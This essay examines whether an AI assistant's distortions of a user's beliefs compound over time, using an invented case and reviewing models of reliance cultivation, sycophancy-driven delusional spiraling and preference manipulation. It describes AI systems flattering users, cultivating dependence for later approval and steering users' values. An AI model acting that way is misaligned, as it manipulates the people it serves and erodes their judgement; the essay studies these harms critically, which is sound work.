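Sharma and colleagues claim that situational disempowerment compounds in one short paragraph at the end of their definitions. They state the main point without hedging: "While single instances of situational disempowerment may seem innocuous, repeated instances compound." They describe the effects more cautiously. When people act on distorted beliefs or inauthentic values, the situations they end up in might reflect those distortions. Over time, people might become less likely to live in circumstances that suit their values, and they might not realise it, much as people can "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship.

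This claim rests on argument rather than measurement. Single transcripts could not have settled it, and Sharma and colleagues leave the study of many sessions with the same person to future work. The argument also has a gap, because it covers how distorted choices could lead someone into the wrong life but not why living that life would make the next choice worse. Without that explanation, the damage grows only as fast as the assistant causes it, and "compound" is too strong a word.

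As distorted choices add up over the years, a gap grows between a person's life and their values. This gap is not itself situational disempowerment. It leads to further disempowerment only if it distorts what the person believes, values or does.

### Six premises

With the missing parts filled in, the argument has six premises:

1. An interaction with an assistant distorts a belief, a value judgement or an action.
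2. The person acts on the distortion.
3. The act changes their options, their companions, the information they get or their habits.
4. The new circumstances feed into later judgements, and nothing corrects the error soon.
5. The distortions lean one way, so they don't cancel.
6. The person's standard of comparison shifts too, so the change goes unnoticed.

Sharma and colleagues state or suggest most of this, but the paragraph doesn't mention two conditions that the conclusion depends on. The errors have to go uncorrected long enough to affect later choices, and they have to tend in the same direction, because errors in different directions mostly cancel out.

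Other researchers have described parts of this chain. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses "cognitive drift" to mean gradual, systematic changes in people's beliefs, confidence and perceptions of reality as they keep using an AI system. "Behavioral drift" refers to the changes in conduct that follow, including what people delegate, what they check and where they look for information. In one example, a person starts by exploring political arguments with an AI system and ends up repeating the system's claims in public without checking them. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) states more generally that the outcomes of people's actions become conditions for their later actions, and acknowledges that earlier theories of human–AI coevolution already contain such loops.

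### Ana's year

In January, Ana asks the assistant about the cancelled weekend. Suppose her partner has taken on extra shifts and is too worried about money to say so. She comes away believing that he cancels plans in order to control her.

She acts on the belief the same night by sending the message. If she had slept on it, she might have woken up less sure and not sent it.

Her partner replies stiffly to the message and goes to stay with his brother, and by March they have separated. Their mutual friends stay closer to him. The assistant encourages her to cancel on friends who drain her, so she sees less of her other friends too. She gets used to turning to the assistant first when something upsets her.

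In June she starts a job in another city, where her manager twice postpones her first review. Her partner or an old friend might have reminded her that she takes cancellations hard. Neither is around, so she asks the assistant, which has a saved note that she left a manipulative man. It suggests she may be facing the same pattern at work.

Through the autumn she asks the assistant about a sister who complains, a colleague who wants favours and a neighbour who drops in too often. Each time it has only her side and recommends a little more distance. None of the answers is outrageous. If the assistant had told her half the time that she was being unfair, the advice might have evened out.

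In December she thinks she has had a good year, because she has protected her time and her peace of mind. In January she would have judged the year by whether she was still on speaking terms with the people she loved.

The conversation in June depends on the assistant retrieving stored information about Ana, which many assistants can now do for their users. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this from adapting within the current conversation and from changing the model itself, neither of which is needed here. An inference that the assistant drew about Ana's partner shapes its advice about her manager, and she may not be able to tell. The same memory could help her, for instance if she had told the assistant that she tends to read too much into cancellations. The question in the paper is therefore whether the feedback corrects, maintains or amplifies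 a pattern.

Ana's year is easy to believe partly because it is a story, and each added step makes a story more vivid but less probable. To use invented figures, if she acts on one distortion in five, one in five of those acts changes her circumstances, and one in five of those changes escapes early correction, then only one distortion in 125 leads to a change that isn't corrected early. That would take more than two years at one distortion a week, but would happen about three times a year at one a day. The argument is therefore much more worrying for people who bring their personal troubles to an assistant every day than for those who do so occasionally.

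### Adding up and compounding

A small formula separates damage that adds up from damage that compounds. It is the present author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented:

next gap = (1 − r + g) × gap + s

The gap is the distance between a person's life and their values, and *s* is the new distortion added at each step. Friends, consequences and second thoughts correct a share *r* of the existing gap at each step. Feedback increases the gap by a share *g*, because a person in the wrong circumstances judges worse. If *g* is zero, earlier distortions don't enlarge later ones. The table starts from a gap of zero and sets *s* to 1 at every step.

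| Case | r | g | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up, no correction | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | Rises by 1 a step |
| Adding up, with correction | 0.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 4.9 | Settles at 5 |
| Compounding, weak feedback | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 8.8 | Settles at 10 |
| Compounding, strong feedback | 0.2 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 33 | Rises faster and faster |

The gap stops growing when each step's correction, minus the feedback, equals the new distortion. This happens at *s* ÷ (*r* − *g*), which is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, with weak feedback. Compounding doubles the damage in this case, but the damage then levels off, so compounding doesn't have to mean that a life runs out of control. Runaway growth requires feedback stronger than correction. That is a much bolder claim, and the paragraph by Sharma and colleagues doesn't commit them to it.

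In the table, the gap after five steps is 5.5 with strong feedback and 5 when the steps simply add up without correction. With so small a difference early on, anyone who looked at Ana in the spring would have had trouble telling which of these futures she was heading for.

The direction of the assistant's errors matters as much as feedback. Suppose the errors push Ana away from people (counted as positive) as often as towards them (negative), and average zero. With *g* at 0.1, her gap then wanders around zero, with a spread about 2.3 times that of a single error (1 ÷ √(1 − 0.9²)), compared with about 1.7 times without feedback. Feedback therefore makes an unlucky run worse, but it doesn't favour either direction. If the errors leaned slightly away from people, averaging 0.2, the gap would settle around 2.

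If Ana stops using the assistant, the effect depends on where the feedback came from. If the feedback came through the assistant's stored notes and her habit of consulting it, *g* falls to zero along with *s*, and ordinary correction shrinks the gap by a fifth at each step. If it came through the loss of her friends, it continues without the assistant. In the strong case, the gap would then keep growing by 5 per cent at each step, even with no new distortions added.

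The formula unrealistically treats a life as one number and holds *r* and *g* fixed. Ana's friends help correct her, so losing them lowers *r*. If *r* fell from 0.2 to 0.08 while *g* stayed at 0.1, a gap that had been settling would start to grow without limit. Formal models of reliance let a person's trust change over time, so they fit the argument better.

### When no single step is the mistake

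Damage can become serious without any feedback. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may try out different settings before the dial returns to where it was. He can then stay there or move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never move down. Moving up looks sensible every week, but if he always does it, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly give the money back to return to 0.

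His preferences are circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000. He therefore can't rank the settings from best to worst, and following his preference each week leads him to a result he finds unacceptable.

It is hard to say what he did wrong. The usual advice is to choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, agrees that this may be good advice, but points out that it doesn't explain the mistake of a man who never made a plan and trusted himself to stop in time. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman locate the mistake in the whole series of choices. They call a reasonably pain-free life a vague project, like writing a good book. The writer has to do a lot of typing, but she doesn't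 have to do it on any particular afternoon. Someone can therefore fail at a vague project without making a single irrational choice. White finds this explanation incomplete too, and suggests judging each choice by a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the person adopted one.

Staying close to other people is also a vague project. Ana didn't have to accept any particular invitation or make any particular phone call, so a reviewer reading the assistant's answers one at a time could approve them all. Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* similarly warns that reviewers who sample replies without the history can miss how an assistant reuses its earlier assumptions. White's proposal offers a way to criticise the year as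 a whole without finding fault with any single week. In January, Ana could reasonably have planned to ask someone who knew her partner before acting on a theory about his motives. She never made that plan, but one can still judge her choices and the assistant's advice against it.

The comparison has limits. Each turn of the dial adds the same small amount of current, however high the setting already is, so the puzzle shows how small changes add up but doesn't support the claim that distortions compound. The self-torturer also knows what he is doing, and his weekly experiments let him feel 0 and 1,000 side by side, so he never loses his standard of comparison. Ana can't go back and try out January in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the puzzle to people who keep the same large concerns throughout, because someone whose concerns have changed may be bound to choose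 inconsistently over time. If Ana has stopped caring about talking things through, her choices in December may serve the concerns she has by then quite well.

### Steps that Ana cannot take back

Quinn's man can never turn the dial down. Most choices are less final, but reversing them often leaves people worse off than when they started. In an example from John Broome, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that submitting to God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither choice is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. Abraham can then reasonably set out for the mountain and, once there, reasonably turn back. But by then he has damaged the trust between father and son, so he would have done better never to set out.

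If Ana learns about the extra shifts in March, she is in a similar position. She can correct the belief in a minute and apologise the same day, but her partner will remember the message. Displacement is the change to her circumstances that remains after the influence has stopped, and the gap formula shows how a little of it adds up. Suppose there is no feedback, a tenth of each distortion is permanent, and the world corrects the rest at the usual rate of 0.2. The correctable part settles at 4.5. The permanent part grows by only 0.1 a step, but it reaches 4.5 after 45 steps and continues to grow.

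Irreversibility matters to the argument because it turns a passing error into a lasting one. It doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong, since having children is irreversible, and so is turning down a job that somebody else then takes. How often errors become lasting depends on what people ask about. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but if someone follows advice to send an ultimatum, resign or break with a parent, the effects can outlast the mood in which they asked for it.

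### Where the chain can break

Critics can dispute every premise of the argument, starting with the distortion. Ana was angry before she opened the assistant and might have decided on her own that her partner was manipulative. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants more often validated what users already believed than made something up. If so, the assistant is responsible only for the difference it made, which may have been just enough certainty for her to press "send". In the formula, *s* must represent only that difference, not her whole error.

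People also say a great deal that they never act on. But Sharma and colleagues found users who moved home or confronted people they took for conspirators after an assistant had validated their distorted beliefs. These cases show that such beliefs can lead to action, but not that they commonly do. Less dramatic acts may matter more, such as asking an assistant instead of a sister. Someone who does this often enough has changed where she looks for information, which counts as behavioural drift in the sense used in *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift*.

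Even after acting, people change course by apologising, moving back or finding better jobs. They can also protect themselves beforehand. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes one strategy of taking small, reversible steps before committing, and another of limiting the possible harm, such as by finding somewhere to live before emigrating. An assistant could suggest these strategies, and many probably do. If Ana's assistant had proposed a week apart instead of a final message, the chain of choices would very likely have ended in January.

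But changing course gets harder as the alternatives fade. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe this as path dependence, in which early choices make the chosen path seem easier and make it harder to switch to another. They compare it to confiding in a colleague who responds warmly, then going back to that colleague the next time, while other possible confidants drop out of consideration. An assistant is also available at three in the morning, when few friends are. In a 28-day trial with 981 participants, those who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT came to prefer humans less, and AI more, for talking about personal issues, although a change in stated preference doesn't show that they lost friends.

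People's well-known tendency to favor the present over the future makes it harder still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers one more small indulgence first. Ana could similarly spend a year meaning to ring her old friends, because on any given night the call is awkward and its benefits are months away, while talking to the assistant is easy.

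The most serious objection is that people can correct their mistakes, because friends disagree with them and they notice the consequences of bad decisions. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* points out that a serious error may itself lead someone to start checking an assistant's answers against sources and making the final judgement themselves, even if they go on using it just as much. If the assistant had given Ana disastrous advice in February, she might have trusted it less by June, and her year would have gone better.

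Whether a mistaken impression gets corrected depends on whether the person encounters further evidence. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell explains why bad first impressions last longer than good ones. People spend more time with those they like, so they soon discover if their impression was too favourable, but someone whose impression is too harsh stays away and learns nothing further. Sanbonmatsu (2022) likewise notes that impressions which turn negative tend to stay negative because contact falls, but adds that familiarity can itself reduce liking by revealing differences.

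This partly supports the objection. Denrell's analysis implies that frequent contact makes a harsh impression more likely to change, and in January Ana was seeing her partner all the time, so she had a good chance of finding out that she was wrong about him. The advice to withdraw did the lasting damage, because once she stopped seeing him she lost that chance. A mistakenly good impression doesn't cut off contact in this way. If the assistant had wrongly assured her that a new flatmate was considerate, she would have discovered the mistake within a month.

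Uneven correction can also bias a user's beliefs when the assistant itself has no bias. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant makes 100 mistakes about the people in a user's life, 50 too kind and 50 too harsh. Contact with those people corrects 40 of the overly kind mistakes but only 10 of the overly harsh ones. The user is left with 10 beliefs that are too kind and 40 that are too harsh, which together favour keeping away from people.

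A more direct reason to expect a lean is that an assistant that relies on the user's account will tend to inherit its slant. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) had people rank items for a survival scenario, receive advice from an assistant and then give a final ranking. Those who began with a better ranking got better advice. The more the advice repeated people's own mistakes, the worse their final rankings were. Other things equal, advice that overlapped more with the user's ranking was better, so the damage came from agreement with the mistakes rather than from agreement in general. A single ranking task is very different from a year of someone's life, but it shows how an assistant's errors can depend on the user's own. Such errors are less likely to cancel out, though they may lean in different directions for different people. An assistant could draw Ana away from people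 and draw an over-trusting user further into a bad friendship, and an average over the two might show no drift.

The effects of good advice also compound. Suppose the assistant had told Ana that it couldn't know her partner's motives and suggested asking him. She might have learnt about the shifts and kept the relationship and the friends who came with it, and those friends would have helped her judge her manager more fairly in June. Anthropic believes that the vast majority of AI use is beneficial. If so, the typical user's life may be improving through the same compounding. This is a strong objection to any claim about users in general, but a weaker one to a claim about a minority, because benefits to one person don't undo the harm to another.

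One difficulty for the last premise, about shifting standards, is that people drifted into careers and marriages long before chatbots existed. In *Opting*, the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit contrasted drifting into a course that will transform oneself with deliberately choosing one. Ana would judge the year differently in December than in January, but many contented parents also once dreaded having children, and the change in judgment alone doesn't show that the assistant harmed her.

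Distorted choices can compound even if a person's standards don't shift. Ana could know that her life was going wrong and still be unable to repair it. But a shift in standards lowers *r*, because people don't correct what they don't notice. Sharma and colleagues suggest, with social media in mind, that gradual habituation could keep users from noticing the drawbacks until they depend on a technology they have mixed feelings about. Those mixed feelings would be a sign that users had kept some of their old standards.

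The objection that lives drift anyway is harder to answer, because it requires subtracting the drift that would have happened without the assistant. If Ana would have settled at a gap of 5 without the assistant and settles at 10 with it, the assistant accounts for half of the gap. If she would otherwise have taken her quarrels to a friend who always sided with her, the comparison might have favoured the assistant.

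### What the argument needs

These objections narrow the argument but don't refute it. "Repeated instances compound" can't be true of distortions in general, because many lead to no action, and friends or contrary facts correct many of the others. The argument can hold only for people whose distortions lean in one direction more than they would have without the assistant. These people must also act in ways that are hard to undo or that cut them off from whoever would have corrected them. For them not to notice the loss of control, the way they judge their lives must change along with their lives.

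Feedback weaker than correction is enough to leave a person with twice the gap they would otherwise have had, which is already a serious harm when it affects their closest relationships. The argument therefore doesn't depend on runaway feedback, and its defenders would do well not to claim it. Even an assistant that is unbiased on average could cause this harm by repeating each user's own slant back to them, particularly if it recommends distance from those people.

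Whether one distorted choice leads to another depends mainly on whether using an assistant weakens the correction that people would otherwise get. Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which users hand over their judgement and Claude obliges, but friends, colleagues and consequences can still interrupt a loop that runs inside conversations. If Ana had kept her Thursday dinners with an old friend who argued with her, she would probably have ended the year with a small gap that had stopped growing, even if she had received just as much bad advice.

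## Mathematical models of growing reliance and drifting belief

The gap formula held feedback and correction fixed, although Ana brought more and more of her life to the assistant as the year went on. Oberman models that growth directly. The central quantity is reliance, written *e* here, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. At 0.3, Ana does what the assistant recommends three times in ten, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance changes with every exchange:

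next *e* = (1 − decay) × *e* + cultivation × (1 − *e*)

The first term is the old reliance, which decays if nothing renews it, and the second is new reliance. "Cultivation" is how strongly a message builds dependence, for example by flattering the user. It affects only behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so reliance grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If every message builds dependence, reliance settles at cultivation ÷ (cultivation + decay), which is a half when the two are equal and a sixth when decay is five times cultivation.

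A message can make someone more reliant on an assistant without changing what they do. Suppose Ana has already decided to visit her sister, and the assistant tells her to go, adding that few people are so thoughtful. Someone checking that message for bad advice would find none, but Ana may be slightly more willing to follow the next one.

### When building reliance pays

The adviser in the model maximises the user's total approval over the whole relationship. It can send either a plain answer, which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, or a cultivating message, which does build reliance but is slightly less useful. The cultivating message gets slightly less approval now but raises approval later, because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher.

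In the paper's worked example, a cultivating message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 once and raises reliance from zero to 0.01. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round and nothing decays, so the adviser gains 0.01 of approval in every later round. If later approval counted in full, ten rounds of gains would make up for the initial loss.

Later approval usually counts for less, and the discount factor sets how much less. At 0.95, the next round's approval is worth 95 per cent of this round's, the one after that about 90 per cent, and so on. All the later rounds together are then worth 19 present ones, so the message returns 0.19 for its cost of 0.1. At 0.9 they are worth only 9, and the message returns 0.09, which is a loss. The break-even point is about 0.909, where the later rounds are worth exactly ten. The general formula is:

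patience threshold = cost ÷ (approval gain × cultivation + cost × (1 − decay))

Above the threshold, the adviser does best by giving up some approval now to build reliance, while below it the best strategy is just to answer.

Even a patient adviser eventually stops cultivating reliance, because each message adds less of it than the one before. At a discount factor of 0.95, the return on a cultivating message is 0.19 × (1 − *e*), which falls to 0.1 when reliance (*e*) reaches about 0.474. Starting from zero, that takes 64 cultivating messages in a row. The adviser then gives only plain answers, and reliance stays at that level because nothing decays in the example. At a discount factor of 0.99, reliance would climb to about 0.9.

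These results are sensitive to how quickly reliance fades. If it faded by 5 per cent a round, the threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, and the adviser at 0.95 would never cultivate reliance.

For Ana's case, the most doubtful assumption is that building reliance lowers approval. In the experiments on personal conflicts described earlier, people rated the sycophantic model's answers higher than the franker one's. If flattery raises approval immediately, there is no loss for later gains to make up for, and Oberman notes that without that loss, the patience threshold drops to zero. An assistant trained only on immediate ratings could then build reliance as a by-product. The threshold matters more for tactics that users mildly dislike, such as holding back part of an answer so that they have to return for it.

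### What the person loses

Oberman compares what the person could have achieved at the start with no adviser and what they can expect now, judging both by the values they started with. The difference splits up as follows:

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for helpful advice

Ana's displacement is the separation, the lost friends and the move. Her lost guarantee is the difference between what she could still achieve on her own from this new position and what she can be sure of achieving while she follows the advice as often as she does, even if the advice turns bad. The credit subtracts however much better the actual advice does than that worst case, so the total loss can be zero or negative.

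In the worked example, the person chooses each round between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy alternative worth 0. Without the adviser, they would always choose the hard task. Both of the adviser's messages push the easy alternative, so at a reliance of 0.474 the person is guaranteed a value of only 0.526 per round. Each round starts afresh, so there is no displacement.

Suppose the adviser always recommends the hard task instead. The person gets the full 1 every round, and the credit exactly cancels the lost guarantee. But they still follow advice 47 per cent of the time and would suffer for it if the advice changed, so Oberman says the adviser's kindness does not restore the guarantee.

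### Caps and resets

One safeguard is to cap reliance at a level that the conversation cannot raise. This limits the lost guarantee to cap ÷ (1 − discount factor), as a share of everything the person could have had. Over a long relationship, even a cap that sounds strict may therefore guarantee very little. With a discount factor of 0.95, a cap of 1 per cent limits the loss to a fifth, but a cap of 5 per cent limits it to 100 per cent, which is no limit. The general bound is cautious, however, and in the simple example above the share lost can never exceed the cap.

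It is also unclear who would enforce a cap on a person. Ana could resolve to always talk to her sister before acting on the assistant's advice about her family. But if the assistant can persuade her that her sister doesn't understand, her resolution isn't a cap in Oberman's sense.

The other safeguard is a reset, which returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. In a 15-round session, the first message can bring gains in the 14 rounds that follow. With a discount factor of 0.95, those rounds are worth 9.7 present rounds, so the message gains 0.097, which is too little to make cultivating reliance worthwhile at any point in the session. In a 16-round session the gain is 0.102, which is enough.

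The incentive to cultivate reliance appears suddenly when sessions lengthen from 15 rounds to 16, but the amount of reliance it produces grows gradually with session length. In a 16-round session, cultivating is worthwhile only in the first message, and reliance reaches just 0.01 before the reset erases it. By the same formulas, an adviser in 100-round sessions would cultivate for the first 54 rounds and bring reliance to about 0.42.

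A more serious problem with applying this result to real assistants is that a developer can clear an assistant's memory but not Ana's habit of relying on it. If she opens a fresh conversation as trusting as she left the last one, the assistant still benefits from having cultivated her reliance earlier, so the reset removes very little of the incentive to do so. Oberman allows for users who are already trusting when a session begins, and points out that a reset leaves their reliance high. But the proof that resets remove the incentive requires reliance to return to the same level regardless of how much the adviser cultivated it before.

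Neither safeguard undoes displacement. In the paper's illustration, a person begins in a good situation, and the adviser keeps pushing them towards a bad one they cannot leave. If a cap holds reliance at 5 per cent, the chance that the person is still in the good situation shrinks by a twentieth every round, to about 8 per cent after 50 rounds. This is a worst case, since the adviser always pushes the same way and the person can never recover. But it shows that weak influence is enough to cause displacement when the steps are irreversible and the errors lean in one direction, which are two of the conditions in the argument about compounding.

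Oberman argues more broadly against the old proposal to make AI safe by confining it to answering questions. The proposal fails in the model because a check at launch cannot limit the influence that builds up over later conversations.

### Advice people use, and skills they lose

People in the model either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway, but real people often use advice to arrive at a different choice. Oberman gives the example of a driver who sees the recommended turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Ana might read that her partner sounds controlling, notice how one-sided her own account was, and ring him. Leaving out these responses makes the loss look larger than it is, because someone who can also use advice as information can guarantee an outcome at least as good as someone who can't.

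In the model, reliance also rises with cultivation regardless of the quality of the advice. This worst-case assumption is deliberate, but it excludes the possibility that Ana would trust the assistant less after disastrous advice in February.

The model also holds the person's values and skills fixed. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models the loss of skill. It assumes that people get better at tasks they do themselves and worse at tasks they delegate to an AI, and that they delegate more when the AI seems to do better than they do. If people always delegated the same share, skill would settle at one level regardless of where it started. When the share depends on results, there are two stable outcomes. The person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses the skill.

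Whether a person keeps improving or loses the skill depends on where they start. With the paper's default settings, the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI keeps improving if they initially delegate slightly less than a third of their tasks, but loses the skill if they delegate slightly more than a third. Results can improve for a while even when the person will eventually lose the skill, so they may see no reason to stop. With a better AI, a wider range of starting points leads to lost skill.

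Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a qualitative picture, so its all-or-nothing endings aren't forecasts. The model also fits schoolwork better than quarrels, because it assumes that a teacher or a benchmark scores each piece of work. Nobody scores how Ana handles her partner, and her impression that the assistant handles quarrels better may rest on how good its answers feel.

### How a careful reasoner becomes falsely certain

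Someone who never follows advice can still pick up false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that this can happen without gullibility or wishful thinking. They study "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises each belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about the source of that evidence.

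That assumption is the weak point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana starts out 50 per cent sure that her partner cancels plans to control her. The assistant makes five remarks supporting the idea, and she takes each to be twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Her odds double five times, to 32 to 1, which makes her 97 per cent sure. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the assistant chose the remarks to suit what she had just said, it would have found five for the opposite view had she leaned that way, so the remarks are not evidence about her partner.

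In the simulations, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot responds, and the user updates her belief. The chatbot chooses some responses to validate her opinion and others impartially. If the user thinks the chatbot is impartial, she is more likely to end up confident in something false the more often it validates her opinion.

Chandra and colleagues then try two remedies. The first is a chatbot that never makes anything up. This helps, but the rate of false certainty still rises with sycophancy, because the chatbot can choose true facts that support what the user already believes. Ana's partner did cancel two weekends and may well have been short with her on the phone, so a chatbot could mention only those things without making anything up.

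The second remedy is to warn the user, who then suspects sycophancy and tries to estimate how much of it there is during the conversation. This greatly lowers the rate of false certainty. But when the chatbot validates the user between 10 and 50 per cent of the time, false certainty is still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Warned users do better against a chatbot that flatters most of the time, because they soon notice and stop listening. When the chatbot flatters moderately, they are right to give its answers some weight, and on average they move towards the truth, but a minority get an unlucky run of agreement and mistake it for evidence.

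Combining the two remedies, warning users and limiting the chatbot to true statements, also causes problems. A truthful sycophant misleads warned users more often than one that makes things up. The paper's tentative explanation is that selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention. With the truthful chatbot, warned users also lose their advantage against heavy flattery, and they end up falsely certain more often as it validates them more often.

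The simulated user gets evidence only from the chatbot, and so is much more isolated than Ana was in January, when Ana could have asked a friend or her partner. The result is therefore most relevant to people who have already lost the people who used to correct them.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar result with simpler mathematics. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each thinks it 70 per cent likely that a friend is avoiding them. Seventy put that idea to a chatbot and 30 put the opposite, and the chatbot gives each of them examples that fit the idea they put to it. Afterwards, 70 people are almost certain that the friend is avoiding them and 30 are almost certain that she isn't, though nobody has learnt anything about her. The average belief is still 70 per cent, so a study that tracked only the average would find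 no effect.

They tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and said how sure they were, then did the same with two more sequences from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. With ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot gave random even numbers regardless of people's guesses, 29.5 per cent found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. A chatbot told to confirm people's guesses had about the same effect as the ordinary one.

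As predicted, more people found the rule after seeing sequences that contradicted their guesses than after seeing sequences that confirmed them (14.1 against 8.4 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant. A five-minute puzzle also differs greatly from a belief about a partner, where people have years of evidence and a great deal at stake.

### How long a message keeps its effect

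Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a model to 390,447 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers found these people through a support group and media contacts. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of another and how quickly that effect faded.

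A model in which the chatbot influenced the person fitted the data much better than one in which the person influenced the chatbot but not vice versa. The person's messages had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on the person, but that effect faded faster. The largest effect on average was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, the odds that it would do so again rose about threefold.

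The effect of a single chatbot endorsement on the person halved in less than one of the person's turns. Influence can still build up if the next endorsement arrives before the last one has worn off, but only over minutes or hours. For influence to last through a year like Ana's, something has to carry it from one conversation to the next. The assistant's saved note about a manipulative man could do this, as could the loss of the friends who would have disagreed.

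The 19 people were severe cases, and it is impossible to tell from their transcripts how typical they were. The method shows only that the chatbot's messages helped to predict the person's later ones, and something else, such as a worsening illness, could have driven both. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment to test for causation would be unethical because it would mean trying to make people delusional.

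### When an assistant can change what people want

Training usually treats a person's preferences as fixed scores for the system to maximise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what happens if the system's actions can change those scores.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who likes them and scores each further one at +100. His scores add up to zero after two steps and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him.

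The obvious remedy, scoring everything by Bob's original values, has two problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his values, the system will keep him one and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Following a person's original values can also lead to an outcome that person hates. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who wishes he weren't one.

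Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each:

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Scores by the person's values at each moment | It pays to change the values, as with Bob |
| Scores by the person's final values | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Scores by the person's initial values | The person gets stuck, or ends up like Derek |
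| Scores by the values the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping the person's values improve beyond that, and can still steer them |
| Scores at each moment, without altering how values would have developed | Often little is left except doing nothing |
| The next score only | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Scores by one privileged set of values | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
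| Only what every possible version of the person prefers to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

We can't tell from the formal structure alone whether an influence is acceptable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with exercises that a patient dreads at first and later values, the numbers stay the same, but the influence looks like good therapy. Similarly, a table of Ana's preferences in January and December could not show whether her new independence was growth or damage. We would also need to know how she came to want it, as Christman's test requires.

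The planning horizon matters here, as it does in Oberman's example, but here a developer who shortens it to prevent one kind of influence may encourage another. Bob's conversion benefits only a system that looks far enough ahead, so a shorter horizon prevents it. Clickbait attracts clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so it benefits only a short-sighted system.

Flattery could be of either kind. If Ana came to resent the flattery, longer-term feedback would help, because an assistant that learned from her ratings over months would get higher ratings by being frank. But if the flattery also changed her standards, she would not complain in December, and longer-term feedback would reward the assistant for changing them.

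### From possibility to frequency

A single worked example is enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen. Carroll and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs and admit that the cases are simple. Researchers can also use models to identify the conditions a harm depends on, such as whether flattery lowers approval or whether the user has another source of evidence, and then check those conditions.

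Chandra and colleagues quote a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is a good reason to care about small rates, but multiplying a rate from the simulations by a billion wouldn't show how many real users are harmed. The simulated rate is the share of simulated conversations that end in false certainty, and it depends on what the simulated user believes at the start and on her having nobody else to ask.

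Oberman's figures are likewise illustrative, and the model doesn't tie a round to any length of time. Sixty-four rounds could take one weekend or more than a year of weekly conversations. Decay might be negligible over a weekend but larger with weekly conversations, because Ana would have six days between them to fall back on her own judgement. In the example, a decay of 5 per cent a round was enough to remove the incentive, so the same 64 messages could have different effects in the two cases.

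## Losing oneself in human relationships

Sharma and colleagues give one example of compounding from ordinary life: people can "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. They cite no research for it, though they open their paper with a remark by Søren Kierkegaard, who thought that losing one's self was the greatest danger and could happen almost without a sound. Psychologists who study couples have good evidence that relationships change people, sometimes for the worse. They have less evidence that people fail to notice these changes, and very little about changes over decades, because many of their studies last only months or question people just once.

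### Self-silencing

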